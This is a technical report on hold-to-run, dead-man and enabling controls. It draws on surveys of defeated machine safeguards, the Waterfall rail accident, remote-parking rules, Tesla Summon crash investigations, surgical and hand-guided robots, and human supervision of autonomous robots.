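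Barnett's observations about latches apply more directly to a confirmation gate. On some foot controls, the user pushes a foot against a plate at the back to release a latch, then presses the pedal. In principle these are two deliberate steps, but experienced operators do both in one motion. A hard kick with a flat-toed shoe also gets past most of the lifting gates. A designer who puts a hinged cover over a confirmation button should likewise expect regular users to flip and press in one movement. The cover still protects against accidental bumps, but after a few weeks it may no longer make them stop and think.

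Protection against accidental pressing can also make a control harder to release. Barnett notes that an operator can pull a foot out of an open-sided foot control quickly, and that a cart or box is less likely to trap the foot inside. A slow release matters little for a one-time approval, but a held confirmation relies on the operator being able to let go quickly.

### How often people defeat safeguards

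German accident insurers published the first large study of the defeat of protective devices, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). It drew on estimates from about 1,000 safety experts and detailed examinations of about 200 machines. The experts estimated that people defeated about 37 per cent of protective devices, either permanently or for particular tasks. According to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), the problem affected many newer machines as well as obsolete ones.

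Two later surveys, *A survey on bypassing protective devices and guards in Poland* and DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, covered similar questions. The DGUV survey, the second from Germany, ran from 2020 to 2022.

| Survey | Who answered | Permanently defeated | Temporarily defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apfeld and colleagues, Germany | About 1,000 safety experts | 14% of devices | 23% of devices |
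| *A survey on bypassing protective devices and guards in Poland* | 109 machine operators, 23 experts and engineers | 9.2% of devices | 4.9% of devices |
| DGUV, Germany | 839 people, mostly safety professionals | 10% of machines | 17.2% of machines |

The Polish figures are much lower, but 414 of the companies contacted did not reply. Most answers came from operators, who may be reluctant to report something that could get them into trouble. The German experts, by contrast, were mainly describing other people's behaviour.

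The two German surveys' figures of 37 and 27 per cent are not directly comparable, because the earlier survey counted devices and the later one machines, and the 2006 figure comes from metalworking. In the later survey, respondents from wood and metal companies put the share of machines with defeated devices at 39.6 per cent, so the surveys give little reason to think that the problem has shrunk in that sector. Of all the later respondents, 57 per cent believed that defeat had become less common over the past ten years. All these figures are estimates by people who chose to answer, and DGUV recruited many of them at safety fairs and through social media.

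The reported reasons for defeat are more consistent than the totals. When DGUV asked which tasks most often lead to defeat, 63 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting, 52 per cent setting and adjustment, and 51 per cent repair. In these jobs people need to see the machine move and control it precisely, and a closed guard prevents both. KANBrief likewise attributes much of the problem to machines that lack a safe way to do such work. An enabling switch with reduced speed is meant to provide one, so it is partly a countermeasure against defeat, unless workers find it so slow or tiring that they defeat it too.

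About half of DGUV's respondents said that a superior had known of a defeated safeguard in their company, or in one they supervised, and only 17 per cent could say that this had not happened. Where superiors tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere. DGUV takes this as a sign of how much managers influence safety. The difference could also arise because managers have more reason to tolerate defeated safeguards when their machines are hard to set up safely.

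Machine manufacturers sometimes set a bad example. One in five respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat a safeguard during commissioning or servicing. Some machines arrived with substitute actuators, which make an interlock switch respond as if the guard were closed.

Defeat leads to injuries, although their number is uncertain. A quarter of DGUV's respondents knew of an accident it had caused in a company they worked for or supervised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item on the survey, mentions about 10,000 injuries a year, some fatal.

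Neither German survey shows how often people defeat the controls covered in this report. DGUV grouped two-hand controls with light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats. In that survey, 15 per cent of respondents said that people defeated devices in this group frequently or permanently, compared with 45 per cent for movable guards. The group figure may be too low for two-hand controls, because they occupy both of the worker's hands while the machine runs, whereas light barriers require no action. Enabling switches have no category of their own.

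### Making two buttons harder to defeat

The ISO standard for two-hand controls has separate clauses for the different ways an operator might defeat the control by freeing a hand. The right-hand column below gives a typical countermeasure for each.

| What the operator might do | Typical countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Span both buttons with one hand | Place them further apart than a hand can reach |
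| Use the hand and elbow of the same arm | Place them further apart still, or put a barrier between them |
| Use the forearms or elbows | Recess the buttons so that fingers can reach them but an arm cannot |
| Use one hand and another part of the body, such as a hip or knee | Choose a height and angle that the hip or knee cannot reach |
| Block one button down | Require both buttons to come up before the next stroke |

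These measures can conflict with one another. Buttons placed very far apart are tiring for small people, and a deep recess may be awkward for a gloved hand. ISO therefore makes ergonomics a separate requirement, alongside the prevention of defeat.

A mandatory annex sets out a measurement test for the prevention of defeat, so a manufacturer cannot rely only on judging by eye whether the buttons are far enough apart. The test applies to the finished device, including its covers and the surface around the buttons. The designer should take the dimensions from the annex, because they depend on which combination of hand, elbow and body the layout has to exclude. The standard also calls for a visual inspection and a performance test.

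Measurements of this kind cover only what an operator can do with their own body. A bar with a handle in the middle can press both buttons within half a second of each other and release both after each stroke, which satisfies the logic of even a Type III control. A colleague who presses one of the buttons can also satisfy it. A safety check therefore has to cover the control, the area around the machine and the way people work there. ISSA's workplace checklist for two-hand controls includes resistance to bypassing and a clear view of the danger area.

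A blocked button or switch is easier to detect on a press than on a robot. A press operator has to release the buttons for every part, so the system can detect a taped button within seconds if it requires a full release. A worker teaching a robot may properly hold an enabling switch for several minutes, so the controller cannot distinguish a held switch from a taped one.

The squeeze-to-stop position makes it a little harder to tape the switch in the enabled position, because too much force also stops the robot, but a wide range of forces still works. The small IDEC grip described earlier takes about 3 newtons to hold and 27 to squeeze to the stop position, so a rubber band pressing with 10 newtons would keep it enabled.

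### The dead-man pedal at Waterfall

A railway accident shows how badly a control with a middle position, in this case a pedal, can fail. On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla left Waterfall station with 47 passengers and two crew. It accelerated under full power, entered a curve at about 117 kilometres per hour and overturned, killing the driver and six passengers. Peter McInerney led the state government's Special Commission of Inquiry, which published its *Final Report* in 2005. A companion investigation, the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, gives the most detailed account of the pedal.

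Trains of this type, called Tangara, had a dead-man system meant to stop the train if the driver collapsed or left the controls. The driver had to either hold a pedal in a central position or keep a handle twisted. Too little or too much pressure on the pedal cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. The system was not meant to detect a driver whose attention had wandered.

The investigators found it highly probable that the driver became incapacitated shortly after leaving the station, possibly because of a heart condition. The dead-man system did not stop the train, although its components worked correctly when the investigators tested them after the accident. According to Research Data Australia's summary of the Commission's findings, the pedal stayed in the set position after the driver collapsed, which prevented emergency braking.

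#### How a leg could hold the pedal

The investigators asked three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight (about 118 kilograms) to sit in a train simulator and pretend to be unconscious. With both feet well forward on the pedal, the weight of their legs alone kept it in the central position. One foot could be enough if the volunteer sat with crossed legs. A knee wedged under the desk, or a shoe wedged under the heater above the pedal, had the same effect. Some of the tests were repeated on a moving train, with similar results. The tests show that a collapsed driver could keep the pedal in that position without intending to defeat it, though three people acting unconscious cannot show how often this would happen.

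Measurements of the pedal help explain this. On the accident train and five others, it took between 84 and 96 newtons to press the pedal into its working position. The force could then fall to between 39 and 54 newtons, roughly the weight of 4 to 5.5 kilograms, before the pedal released. The design drawing gave a minimum force for pressing the pedal into position but none for its release. A driver could therefore press firmly once and then hold the pedal there with a slack leg. In the notation used earlier, C, the signal that people are safe, stayed at 1 after S, their actual safety, had fallen to 0.

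A higher release force would have made the dead-man pedal more sensitive to a slack leg, but also harder to hold down through a shift, and drivers were already reporting strain injuries from the system. Enabling switches involve the same compromise. A light hold is comfortable, but a limp or trapped hand can also maintain it.

#### Fourteen years of warnings

The operator knew about the problem by November 1988, the year the trains entered service, when an instructor wrote in a memo that the weight of the driver's legs would hold the pedal while the train was under power. The manufacturer first replied that it could not reproduce the effect, but in March 1991 it accepted that this was theoretically possible for a driver weighing more than 115 kilograms. Letters and risk studies followed for years, but the investigators found no evidence that anybody had improved the system's safety function.

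Routine testing could not reveal the weakness. Drivers checked the pedal's basic operation every day, and every 90 days an engineer pressed it until a lamp came on. These tests confirmed that the pedal responded to a healthy person's foot, but not that it would detect a heavy, unresponsive leg resting on it, as it was meant to.

Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging the stick of a red signal flag between it and the desk. The investigators found matching wear marks in the rear cab of the accident train and in all 29 other cars they sampled at random. Eight of these cars had a gum-like substance in the foot well, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, so the wear does not show how many drivers wedged the pedal. The investigators also heard of elastic bands and bags on the twist handle. They attributed the failure on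 the day of the accident to the driver's weight and posture, not to a flagstick.

The guard, a second crew member at the rear, could have applied the emergency brakes. But the guard's training had not covered how to recognise a speeding train, and some junior guards were reluctant to challenge a driver. This guard realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late. A second person serving as backup for a confirmation gate needs a clear signal of when to act and permission to act without asking first.

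### Vigilance devices and the habit of answering them

A basic dead-man control checks only whether the input is present. Railway vigilance devices also check whether it has changed recently, on the assumption that a wedge or an unconscious person cannot respond to a signal. In the simplest version, a buzzer sounds every minute or so, and the driver has to release the pedal and press it again. The combined condition can be written as

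C(t) = H(t) AND (t − t₀ ≤ T)

H is 1 while the driver holds the control, t₀ is the time of the driver's last recognised action, and T is the longest permitted interval between actions. A flagstick can keep H at 1, but it does not advance t₀, so C falls to 0 once T has passed since t₀.

According to the NSW Ministry of Transport, a typical vigilance device waits, shows a warning light, sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Modern versions depend on speed and are linked to the driver's tasks, so moving the ordinary controls can count as a response. The Tangara trains had no vigilance device. The driver probably last acted about 68 seconds before the train passed a signal close to the accident site. A study for the Special Commission concluded that the device used on another Sydney fleet would have slowed the train enough to prevent it from overturning.

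The investigators did not recommend relying on such devices alone. Even the fastest took up to a minute to complete a cycle, and on other stretches of track a train could reach a dangerous speed sooner. The delay is much more dangerous near a robot, because an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second covers 15 metres in 60 seconds, far more than the distance to somebody beside it. A vigilance check can detect a taped enabling switch or a worker who has passed out, but it does not replace the switch's fast stop when a hand opens or clenches.

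Repeated prompts can also make the response habitual again. At one prompt a minute, a driver responds 480 times in an eight-hour shift, nearly always when nothing is wrong. Trump and Etherton's operators were working at a much faster pace when they made errors, so their results do not show that drivers respond without thinking. But their explanation, that a repeated movement becomes ingrained, also applies to a pedal that always requires the same release and press. An ingrained response shows that the driver can still react to a buzzer, but not that the driver has looked at the track. Approval prompts on a screen raise the same concern, as do checks in cars that require a hand on the wheel.

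Linking the device to ordinary driving tasks reduces this problem because an active driver sees fewer prompts. It helps less if the tasks are routine. Making the timing or the required response unpredictable is another option, but it risks distraction, a concern Trump and Etherton raised about their variable pedal. In another rail investigation, the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, described how the weight of a lower leg can hold a dead-man pedal down. It warned that vigilance controls might be less effective on busy city railways because of the dense traffic and the drivers' workload.

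Pauses in the work are the natural time for a controller to require a full release of an enabling switch. It can do so whenever the robot finishes a movement or the worker stores a point, so that a switch taped down blocks the next step. This adds little effort, because the worker has no reason to keep squeezing while the robot stands still. Requiring a release during a long movement would stop the robot halfway, and frequent stops give workers a reason to tape the switch. Shorter movements avoid that problem but require more presses, which can themselves become habitual.

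### Whether enabling switches reduce injuries

The Waterfall accident is well documented because the investigators measured pedal forces, looked for wear marks and reconstructed how the driver might have been sitting. Accidents with teach pendants need equally close investigation. If a report states only that the enabling switch was on, the contacts may have welded, somebody may have taped the switch, or a colleague outside the robot's reach may have been holding it. Welded contacts suggest a problem with the circuit, tape suggests a problem with the job or the grip, and a colleague holding the switch suggests a problem with how the team shares control. The useful details are the condition of each contact, any residue or wear on the grip, who was holding the switch, and whether the injured person also had an enabling device.

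The case for enabling switches rests on circuit design, laboratory work and experience. None of the studies discussed so far supports it with a field comparison of injury rates. The Japanese analysis of fatal accidents came closest, but it did not compare machines with and without an enabling switch. The German surveys do not show how often workers defeat these switches because the questionnaire did not list them separately.

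A field comparison would be difficult to interpret. Serious robot injuries are rare at any single plant, and accidents that the switch prevents usually go unrecorded. Comparing injuries before and after a rule change would not isolate the switch's effect either. The 1999 American standard also contained rules on who controls the robot and who carries a device, and these could have contributed to any later fall in injuries.

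## Holding a control while the machine steers itself

Cars provide some of the field evidence that industrial enabling switches lack. Several carmakers sell a function that parks the car while the driver stands outside and keeps a finger on a phone or key fob. Software chooses the path, and the person can only let the car continue or stop it. Holding a control to confirm the actions of a robot running on a learned policy would work in much the same way. Surgical robots, hand-guided arms and lane-keeping systems divide the work between person and software differently, which helps show when holding a control protects anybody.

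### Remote-controlled parking

UN Regulation No. 79, the international regulation on steering equipment, sets the conditions for remote-controlled parking in countries that apply it. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018) reproduces the version known as the 02 series of amendments. It lets the car park itself at up to 10 kilometres per hour, with a tolerance of 2, under these rules:

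- The driver starts the manoeuvre and the system controls it. The remote device must not directly influence steering, acceleration or deceleration.
- The driver must actuate the remote device continuously.
- The car must stop immediately if the driver lets go, the signal is lost or the remote device is out of range. The maximum range may not exceed 6 metres.
- The car must also stop immediately if somebody opens a door or the boot.
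- If the system works the accelerator or brakes, the car must detect obstacles, such as pedestrians, and stop to avoid hitting them.

Leaving out the doors, the car has permission to move while

W = I AND H AND K AND (d ≤ d_max) AND O

The parking software's command is I. H, the only input the driver supplies, is 1 while the driver operates the remote device, and K is 1 while the car receives the device's signal. The distance between the car and the device is d, and O is 1 while the car detects nothing in its way.

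Ten kilometres per hour is about 2.8 metres per second, eleven times the usual limit for a robot in manual mode. If drivers release a remote as quickly as people released a robot pendant in the Japanese experiment described earlier, the car travels 1.5 metres before an average driver lets go and 3.9 metres before a slow one does, plus the braking distance. A driver therefore has little chance of saving a child who steps out just behind the car, and the child's safety depends mostly on obstacle detection. Yet the 2018 text still had no uniform test for obstacle detection, and manufacturers had to give the testing body documents and supporting evidence instead. The Hong Kong Transport Department combines the same three conditions of continuous actuation, obstacle detection and an immediate stop.

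#### Distance as a substitute for sight

The 6-metre limit is an indirect way of making sure that the driver can see the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a May 2026 discussion in the responsible UN working party, where experts recalled that the regulation had translated a concern about line of sight into a distance. ISO 20900, the standard for partially automated parking (ISO, 2023), instead describes the vehicle as remaining in the remote driver's line of sight.

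A car can estimate its distance from a phone more easily than it can check whether the person holding the phone can see the car. The distance estimate is also uncertain, because walls and the way the person holds the phone disturb the radio signal. The industry says that having to allow for this error reduces the usable range to 2 or 3 metres, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Someone standing that close to the back of a long car may not see what is in front of it.

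The international carmakers' association therefore proposed a limit of 15 metres. It argued that drivers would have to move about less and have fewer blind areas, and that systems with a longer range had been in use for years without negative feedback or identified safety threats. Canada's expert asked for more data and raised the possibility of misuse. Norway's expert mentioned obstacles, and China's expert said that the proposal misdescribed the situation in China.

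The working party adopted an amended version in September 2026, and the final vote is due in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026). It also supported Japan's request to keep collecting data on accidents and changes in user behaviour. The industry is right that a driver who steps back sees more of a long car, but at 15 metres another parked car is more likely to block the view, and a low object beside the wheels is harder to notice. The claim that nobody has identified a safety threat is also hard to reconcile with the American crash reports on Tesla's Summon, although Summon does more than park a car.

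#### Walking instead of pressing

A 2021 amendment lets drivers show they are attentive by moving continuously instead of continuously actuating the remote device. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021) records that the British expert asked how the driver would know how to stop the car when the interface was a person rather than a remote. The amendment passed by 34 votes to none, with one abstention.

Letting go of a button is an obvious way to stop the car, and a startled person may do it without thinking. If the car moves only while the person is moving, someone who freezes in alarm should stop it, which is an advantage over a button. But someone who jumps back or runs towards a child could keep it moving. In 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted a further amendment, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs. The amendment requires that, where parking relies on the driver's position and movement,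 the driver can switch the function off by a simple and obvious action that the system recognises.

Another change from 2026 lets drivers slow or stop the manoeuvre sooner than the system intended (GlobalAutoRegs lists it among the aims of the 05 series). Under the 2018 rules, a driver with doubts could only stop the car or let it continue. Slowing down is less disruptive than stopping, so a driver has less reason to wait until the danger is certain. In the signal-detection model used earlier for robot operators, a less disruptive false alarm lowers the threshold for acting.

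### Tesla's Summon functions

Tesla's Smart Summon and its replacement, Actually Smart Summon, drive a car to its owner or another chosen place, usually across a car park. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek explains that the owner must hold a button in a phone app to keep the car moving and remains responsible for it.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 6 January 2025, covering an estimated 2,585,000 vehicles. *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025), the opening notice, lists 16 alleged crashes, four with the new version and twelve with the old one. In several, users had "too little reaction time" to avoid the crash, whether they relied on what they could see or on releasing the button. Releasing the button stops the car, so the complaint was that it stopped too late.

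The new version had a longer range and showed live camera pictures in the app. NHTSA also mentions increased latency. The regulator planned to examine the car's top speed, the need for a line of sight, and how much connection delays lengthen the stopping distance.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 3 April 2026 (*Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts*, 2026). By then the count had risen to 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes. Nobody was injured, and almost all the crashes caused only minor damage. NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

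The regulator says incidents occurred in a fraction of 1 per cent of millions of sessions. With two million sessions, for example, 159 incidents would be about one in 12,600. The true rate is probably higher, since owners may not report minor scrapes. The regulator learned of only 15 of the 97 crashes from complaints made to it, and Tesla reported the other 82. A maker's claim to have heard no negative feedback is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has searched the maker's own records.

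#### Why holding the button did not prevent the crashes

Impacts typically happened early in a session, most often with parking gates, neighbouring cars and short bollards. NHTSA reports that the app did not give users a complete view around the car, so they could not easily tell whether the car was about to hit something, for instance while it was reversing close to a kerb.

A parked car often has little clearance when it starts to move. Suppose it reverses at 1 metre per second with a bollard half a metre behind it. A user who takes 0.53 seconds to let go, the average from the pendant experiment, releases the button just after the car hits the bollard. Moving off more slowly or checking the clearance before the first movement would help, but a more responsive button would make little difference.

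The investigators found that in three crashes the user had not told the car to stop or pause. Two happened in snowy car parks, where snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras. The software did not detect the blockage, and the cars ran into parked vehicles. The user could have seen the obstructed camera in the app. In the third crash, the car did not yield to a gate arm across a garage exit.

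These users only had to leave a finger in place for the car to keep going. A held control gives no protection when a person keeps holding because nothing seems wrong. The snow cases have a further weakness, because a user who watches through the car's own cameras loses sight of the obstacle at the same moment that the software stops detecting it. Someone watching the car directly from the car park might have seen it.

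Tesla responded with six software updates. Four improved the detection of blocked cameras, one improved the response to moving gates, and one added object detection by a separate neural network. As NHTSA describes them, none changed the button. The updates were a reasonable response to crashes in which the user saw too little or reacted too late, but the investigation therefore did not test whether a better hold-to-run control would have helped.

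A phone also makes a poor enabling switch. Shida (2026) writes in *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots* that safety functions on robot pendants have to use hardwired devices instead of touchscreen controls. Shida markets such devices for IDEC, but a touchscreen does lack a squeeze-to-stop position, so a frightened person who presses harder keeps the button held.

### Hand-guided industrial arms

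With hand guiding, a worker moves the arm by pushing a handle on it or near its tool. A sensor measures the push, and the controller turns it into motion. In the simplest form, the commanded speed v is proportional to the force F:

v = F / b

The constant b determines how heavy the arm feels. If b is 100 newton-seconds per metre, a push of 20 newtons moves the arm at 0.2 metres per second in the direction of the push. If the handle has a three-position switch, the operator can permit and direct the motion with the same grip.

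When the operator lets go, the force drops to zero, which brings the commanded speed to zero, and the switch opens. The switch is still necessary because force sensors drift. If the sensor reads 2 newtons with nobody touching the handle, the formula gives a speed of 20 millimetres per second, and without the switch the arm would creep towards whatever is in its way.

A worker guiding a robot by a handle has a hand very close to the hazard, but can also feel the handle pull or push against the palm when the robot goes wrong. Grip reflexes may therefore be more useful here than with a pendant, which doesn't move with the robot. These reflexes usually tighten the grip, however, so they stop the arm only if the extra force pushes the switch past its middle position.

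Shida describes a two-part job under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. The worker controls the motion during the collaborative part, then presses a hold-to-run button to have the robot carry out an automated task. For example, a worker might guide a windscreen up to a car body and then hold the button while the arm fits it. The worker may stand in the same place throughout but stops choosing the motion when the automated part begins.

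At that changeover, a worker may keep pushing the handle to correct the arm and find that it no longer follows. The change of mode needs to be easy to feel or see. The robot could also stop when the worker pushes firmly against its planned direction, since the push is good evidence that the worker disagrees with the movement.

Shida says pendants for Class II robots, which include most industrial arms, must have a three-position device. For the small, slow Class I robots, the manufacturer uses a risk assessment to decide whether to include one. Shida suggests the device may be a good option if people guide the arm by hand.

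### Surgical robots

In most robotic surgery, a surgeon sits at a console a few metres from the patient and moves two hand controllers. The instruments copy the movements on a smaller scale. Software filters out tremor and limits the motion, but the surgeon chooses where each instrument goes.

On the da Vinci surgical system, a sensor at the viewer detects whether the surgeon's head is in place. If the surgeon looks up to speak to a nurse, the instruments stop following the hand controllers and hold their position under power, because an instrument that went limp while gripping tissue could injure the patient. A robot that went limp while holding a heavy load could also cause harm.

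The clutch foot pedal disconnects the hand controllers while the surgeon presses it, so that the surgeon can move both hands back to a comfortable position without moving the instruments. Other pedals deliver electrical current for cutting or sealing tissue, but only while the surgeon presses them. Pressing a pedal can therefore either suspend motion or start something hazardous, and a surgeon who presses the wrong one can burn tissue by accident. A broken wire in a simple clutch switch would leave the instruments connected to the hand controllers, which is the opposite of how an enabling switch fails.

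Head sensing is a useful model because it links permission to a view of the work. Remote parking does this only roughly, by limiting how far the driver can be from the car, and a phone button does not do it at all. But a head in the viewer shows only that the surgeon can see the picture. The surgeon may be looking at the left instrument while the right one presses on tissue outside the camera's field of view, which endangers the patient even though the head sensor is working properly.

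Evidence on how often these controls fail is hard to interpret. American hospitals and manufacturers send the Food and Drug Administration reports of instruments that moved unexpectedly, but these reports often do not establish the cause. They also do not record how often the head sensor stopped a movement that would have caused harm, so they cannot be used to calculate its failure rate or benefit.

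### Hands on the steering wheel

A lane-keeping system steers the car while the driver sits at the wheel. The 2018 text reproduced by the Australian Government requires such a system to detect whether the driver is holding the steering wheel. If the driver is not holding it, a visual warning must appear within 15 seconds. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 417 metres in that time.

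The wheel sensor is closer to the vigilance devices on trains than to a hold-to-run control such as a parking remote. The car does not stop when the driver lets go of the wheel, because an immediate stop in a motorway lane could cause a collision.

#### What the sensor measures

Many cars check for a hand on the wheel by measuring the small twisting force it produces. An attentive driver with a light, even hold may produce too little force and get a warning. A weight on one side of the rim produces enough, so drivers have hung weights on the wheel or wedged fruit and bottles into it, and sellers have offered weights made for this purpose. Some cars instead have a touch-sensitive rim, which a simple weight does not satisfy, but it still detects only contact.

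Neither sensor measures attention. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, or watch the road with both hands in their lap. An eye-tracking camera comes closer, but people can look at a hazard without recognising it. Holding the wheel has the more modest benefit of letting the driver begin to steer sooner.

The regulation uses another clue, whether the driver steers, for a related function that corrects the steering only briefly, for example when a car drifts towards a lane marking. If the function intervenes twice within 180 seconds and the driver does not steer during the intervention, the car must sound a warning. From the third intervention, the warning must last at least ten seconds longer than the previous one. A failure to steer when a driver normally would is more informative than a hand resting on the rim, although the warning comes only after the car has drifted more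 than once.

#### Limiting what the software can do before the driver reacts

The driver can always override lane keeping, and the force needed must not exceed 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms. The regulation also limits how sharply the system may steer. In a car, the sideways acceleration must not exceed about 3 metres per second squared, nor its rate of increase, averaged over half a second, 5 metres per second cubed.

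These limits give the driver some time to react. Suppose the software steers wrongly on a straight road but stays within both limits. Ignoring tolerances and the averaging, the car moves sideways by 5t³/6 metres during the first 0.6 seconds, then accelerates sideways at a steady 3 metres per second squared. It has moved about 0.12 metres after 0.53 seconds and about 1.9 metres after 1.42 seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. A driver who reacts in 0.53 seconds could therefore keep the car in its lane, but one who takes 1.42 seconds would probably be in the next lane by then. If a fault made the car exceed the limits, both drivers would have less time.

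### Permitting a movement without choosing it

| System | Who can see the hazard | Who chooses the motion | Speed | Time or distance to stop | Effect of letting go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote parking | Driver, usually from one side, and the car's sensors | Software | Up to 10 km/h | "Immediately", with no time given | Car stops |
| Tesla's Summon | User, directly or through the app, and the car's cameras | Software, after the user picks a destination | Low | Depends partly on the phone connection | Car stops |
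| Hand guiding, guided part | Worker, who also feels the arm | Worker | Set for the application | Measured for each robot | Arm stops |
| Hand guiding, automated part | Worker beside the arm | Program | Set for the application | Measured for each robot | Arm stops |
| Surgical robot | Surgeon, within the camera's view | Surgeon | Follows the surgeon's hands | Depends on the system | Instruments hold still when the head leaves the viewer |
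| Lane keeping | Driver and the car's sensors | Software | Road speed | No automatic stop on release | Warning within 15 seconds |

A surgeon or a worker guiding a robot arm knows what the next movement should be, so a movement in any other direction is immediately suspicious. Summon users know only the destination, so when the car starts to reverse, they have to judge from what they can see whether it is leaving the parking space correctly or about to hit something. The early impacts fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the users also had a poor view and little clearance.

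For a person who only permits motion, two things have to go right. The person has to recognise the danger, and then has to let go early enough. If N is the event of recognising it, the chance of a timely stop is

P(stop in time) = P(N) × P(release in time | N)

If users recognise eight dangers in ten and release the button in time for half of those, they prevent four collisions in ten. A button with no delay might increase the number of timely stops, but users could still prevent at most eight collisions in ten, because they would miss the other two dangers. Better sight lines, a preview of the path and a slower start could help users both recognise danger and release in time. A closed switch is therefore weak evidence that the person agrees to a particular movement, and better evidence that they are still there and have not yet found a reason to stop.

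The user's contribution also depends on noticing dangers the machine misses. Suppose the car's software overlooks one obstacle in 1,000 and the user fails to stop the car for one in ten. If these failures are independent, the two together miss one obstacle in 10,000. If the user sees only what the car's cameras show, and the software's misses all come from blocked cameras, the user may catch none of them, in which case the two together still miss one in 1,000.

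## Judging when a held control cannot protect people from an autonomous robot

The user of a self-parking car can stop it but does not choose its path, and in the Summon crashes holding a button often gave little protection. A held control can still protect people from a robot that chooses its own motion if four conditions are met:

- The holder can see the hazard and everyone it might reach.
- The holder can recognise the danger early enough to act.
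- Letting go ends the danger.
- The holder has few enough machines to watch.

Suppose a factory canteen has a wheeled, one-armed robot controlled by a learned policy. The robot lifts a 20-kilogram pot of soup off the stove, carries it across the kitchen and puts it on the serving counter. A cook holds an enabling switch while other staff work nearby.

| Condition | How to check it | How it can fail in the kitchen |
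|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Stand in the cook's place while a colleague goes to every spot the robot can reach | The pot hides somebody bending down at an oven |
| Recognising | Compare the time between the first sign of danger and contact with the reaction and stopping times | A turn towards a colleague looks like the turn towards the counter |
| Stopping | Release the switch at every stage of the job, with cold water in the pot | The arm freezes while it is pouring |
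| Workload | Time how long each robot goes unwatched | The cook is also watching a robot at the dishwasher |

### People without a switch

If the cook cannot see the colleague at the oven, moving the cook a metre to one side may solve that. But the colleague still has no switch, so if they notice the pot first, they can only shout, and the cook then needs time to understand and let go.

*Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a similar division of roles in workshops where dancers moved close to robot arms. A separate person watched each robot with a hand over a red stop button. In one filmed incident, a dancer pulled their own arms in and glanced at the button operator. Seven seconds later, the robot arm quickly changed direction towards the dancer's legs. The operator pressed the button about two seconds after that, when the robot arm was close to the dancer's thigh. The dancer may have sensed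 trouble first but could not stop the robot, and the operator only just stopped it in time despite having no other task.

In a robot cell, everyone inside the fence can carry an enabling device. Kitchen staff need their hands free, so automatic sensing suits them better. The manufacturer Mantis Robotics (2026) says its industrial arm detects moving objects within its working range and adjusts its speed, with safety functions certified to performance level d. If so, such sensing could protect people whom the person holding the control cannot see. It helps less when the main danger is hot soup the arm is handling, because the arm can stop half a metre from a colleague and still splash them.

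Training the policy to avoid people is a weaker safeguard. *HABIT* (2026), which presents a dataset for robots that work around people, describes an early version of a waste-sorting task in which the operators demonstrating the task paused the robot when somebody approached. The policy trained on these demonstrations frequently collided with people. When the researchers told the operators to have the robot retreat instead, the policy learned to avoid an approaching person. An inspector could not tell from the finished robot which kind of demonstration it had learned from, so the designer still needs a separate safety function.

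### Recognising a dangerous movement in time

A worker who taught a robot its path knows where the arm should go next, but the cook may not. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that a person who decides when to intervene must watch the robot continuously and predict accurately what it will do.

Let t_w be the warning time, from the first recognisable sign of danger to contact. With the reaction, controller and braking times used earlier, the holder can stop the robot in time if

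t_w > t_h + t_c + t_b

Suppose the pot is half a metre from a colleague and starts moving towards them at 250 millimetres per second, so it will reach them in 2.0 seconds. For the first second, the movement looks like the usual turn towards the counter, which leaves the cook 1.0 second of warning. If the controller takes 0.1 seconds to respond and braking takes 0.05, a cook who lets go in 0.53 seconds stops the pot in time, but one who takes 1.42 seconds does not. If the cook had known the path and recognised the wrong turn at once, either reaction time would have been short enough.

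#### An experiment with good and poor robots

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that tried to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards a different hole. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a script. Without correction, it would have succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts for half the participants and 25 per cent for the rest.

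| Measure | Poor robot (25% success) | Good robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected unnecessarily | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at the first correction, for direct movements | 4.6% | 14.2% |

Each person with the poor robot faced 48 failures and let about five happen. Each person with the good robot faced 16 and let an average of about 0.5 happen. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the good robot more and miss more of its mistakes. They suggest that people instead held it to a higher standard, and gave the poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly about to fail.

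People also corrected the poor robot very late. The remaining 4.6 per cent of the path corresponds to about 0.7 seconds at a steady speed. A slow arm could brake in that time, but the remaining distance varied so much that many corrections must have come almost at the end.

The participants had little reason to hurry, since the worst outcome was a misplaced shape. People might act sooner to protect a colleague. But even the good robot failed one attempt in four, which gave the participants a reason to stay alert. The experiment did not test how well people watch a robot that fails once a month.

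One possible remedy is legible motion, which exaggerates the robot's direction early so that an observer can guess its goal. Wang and colleagues found that legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people predicted failures, but they tested only ten people in each combination of conditions and could have missed a moderate benefit.

#### Waiting for the robot to get stuck

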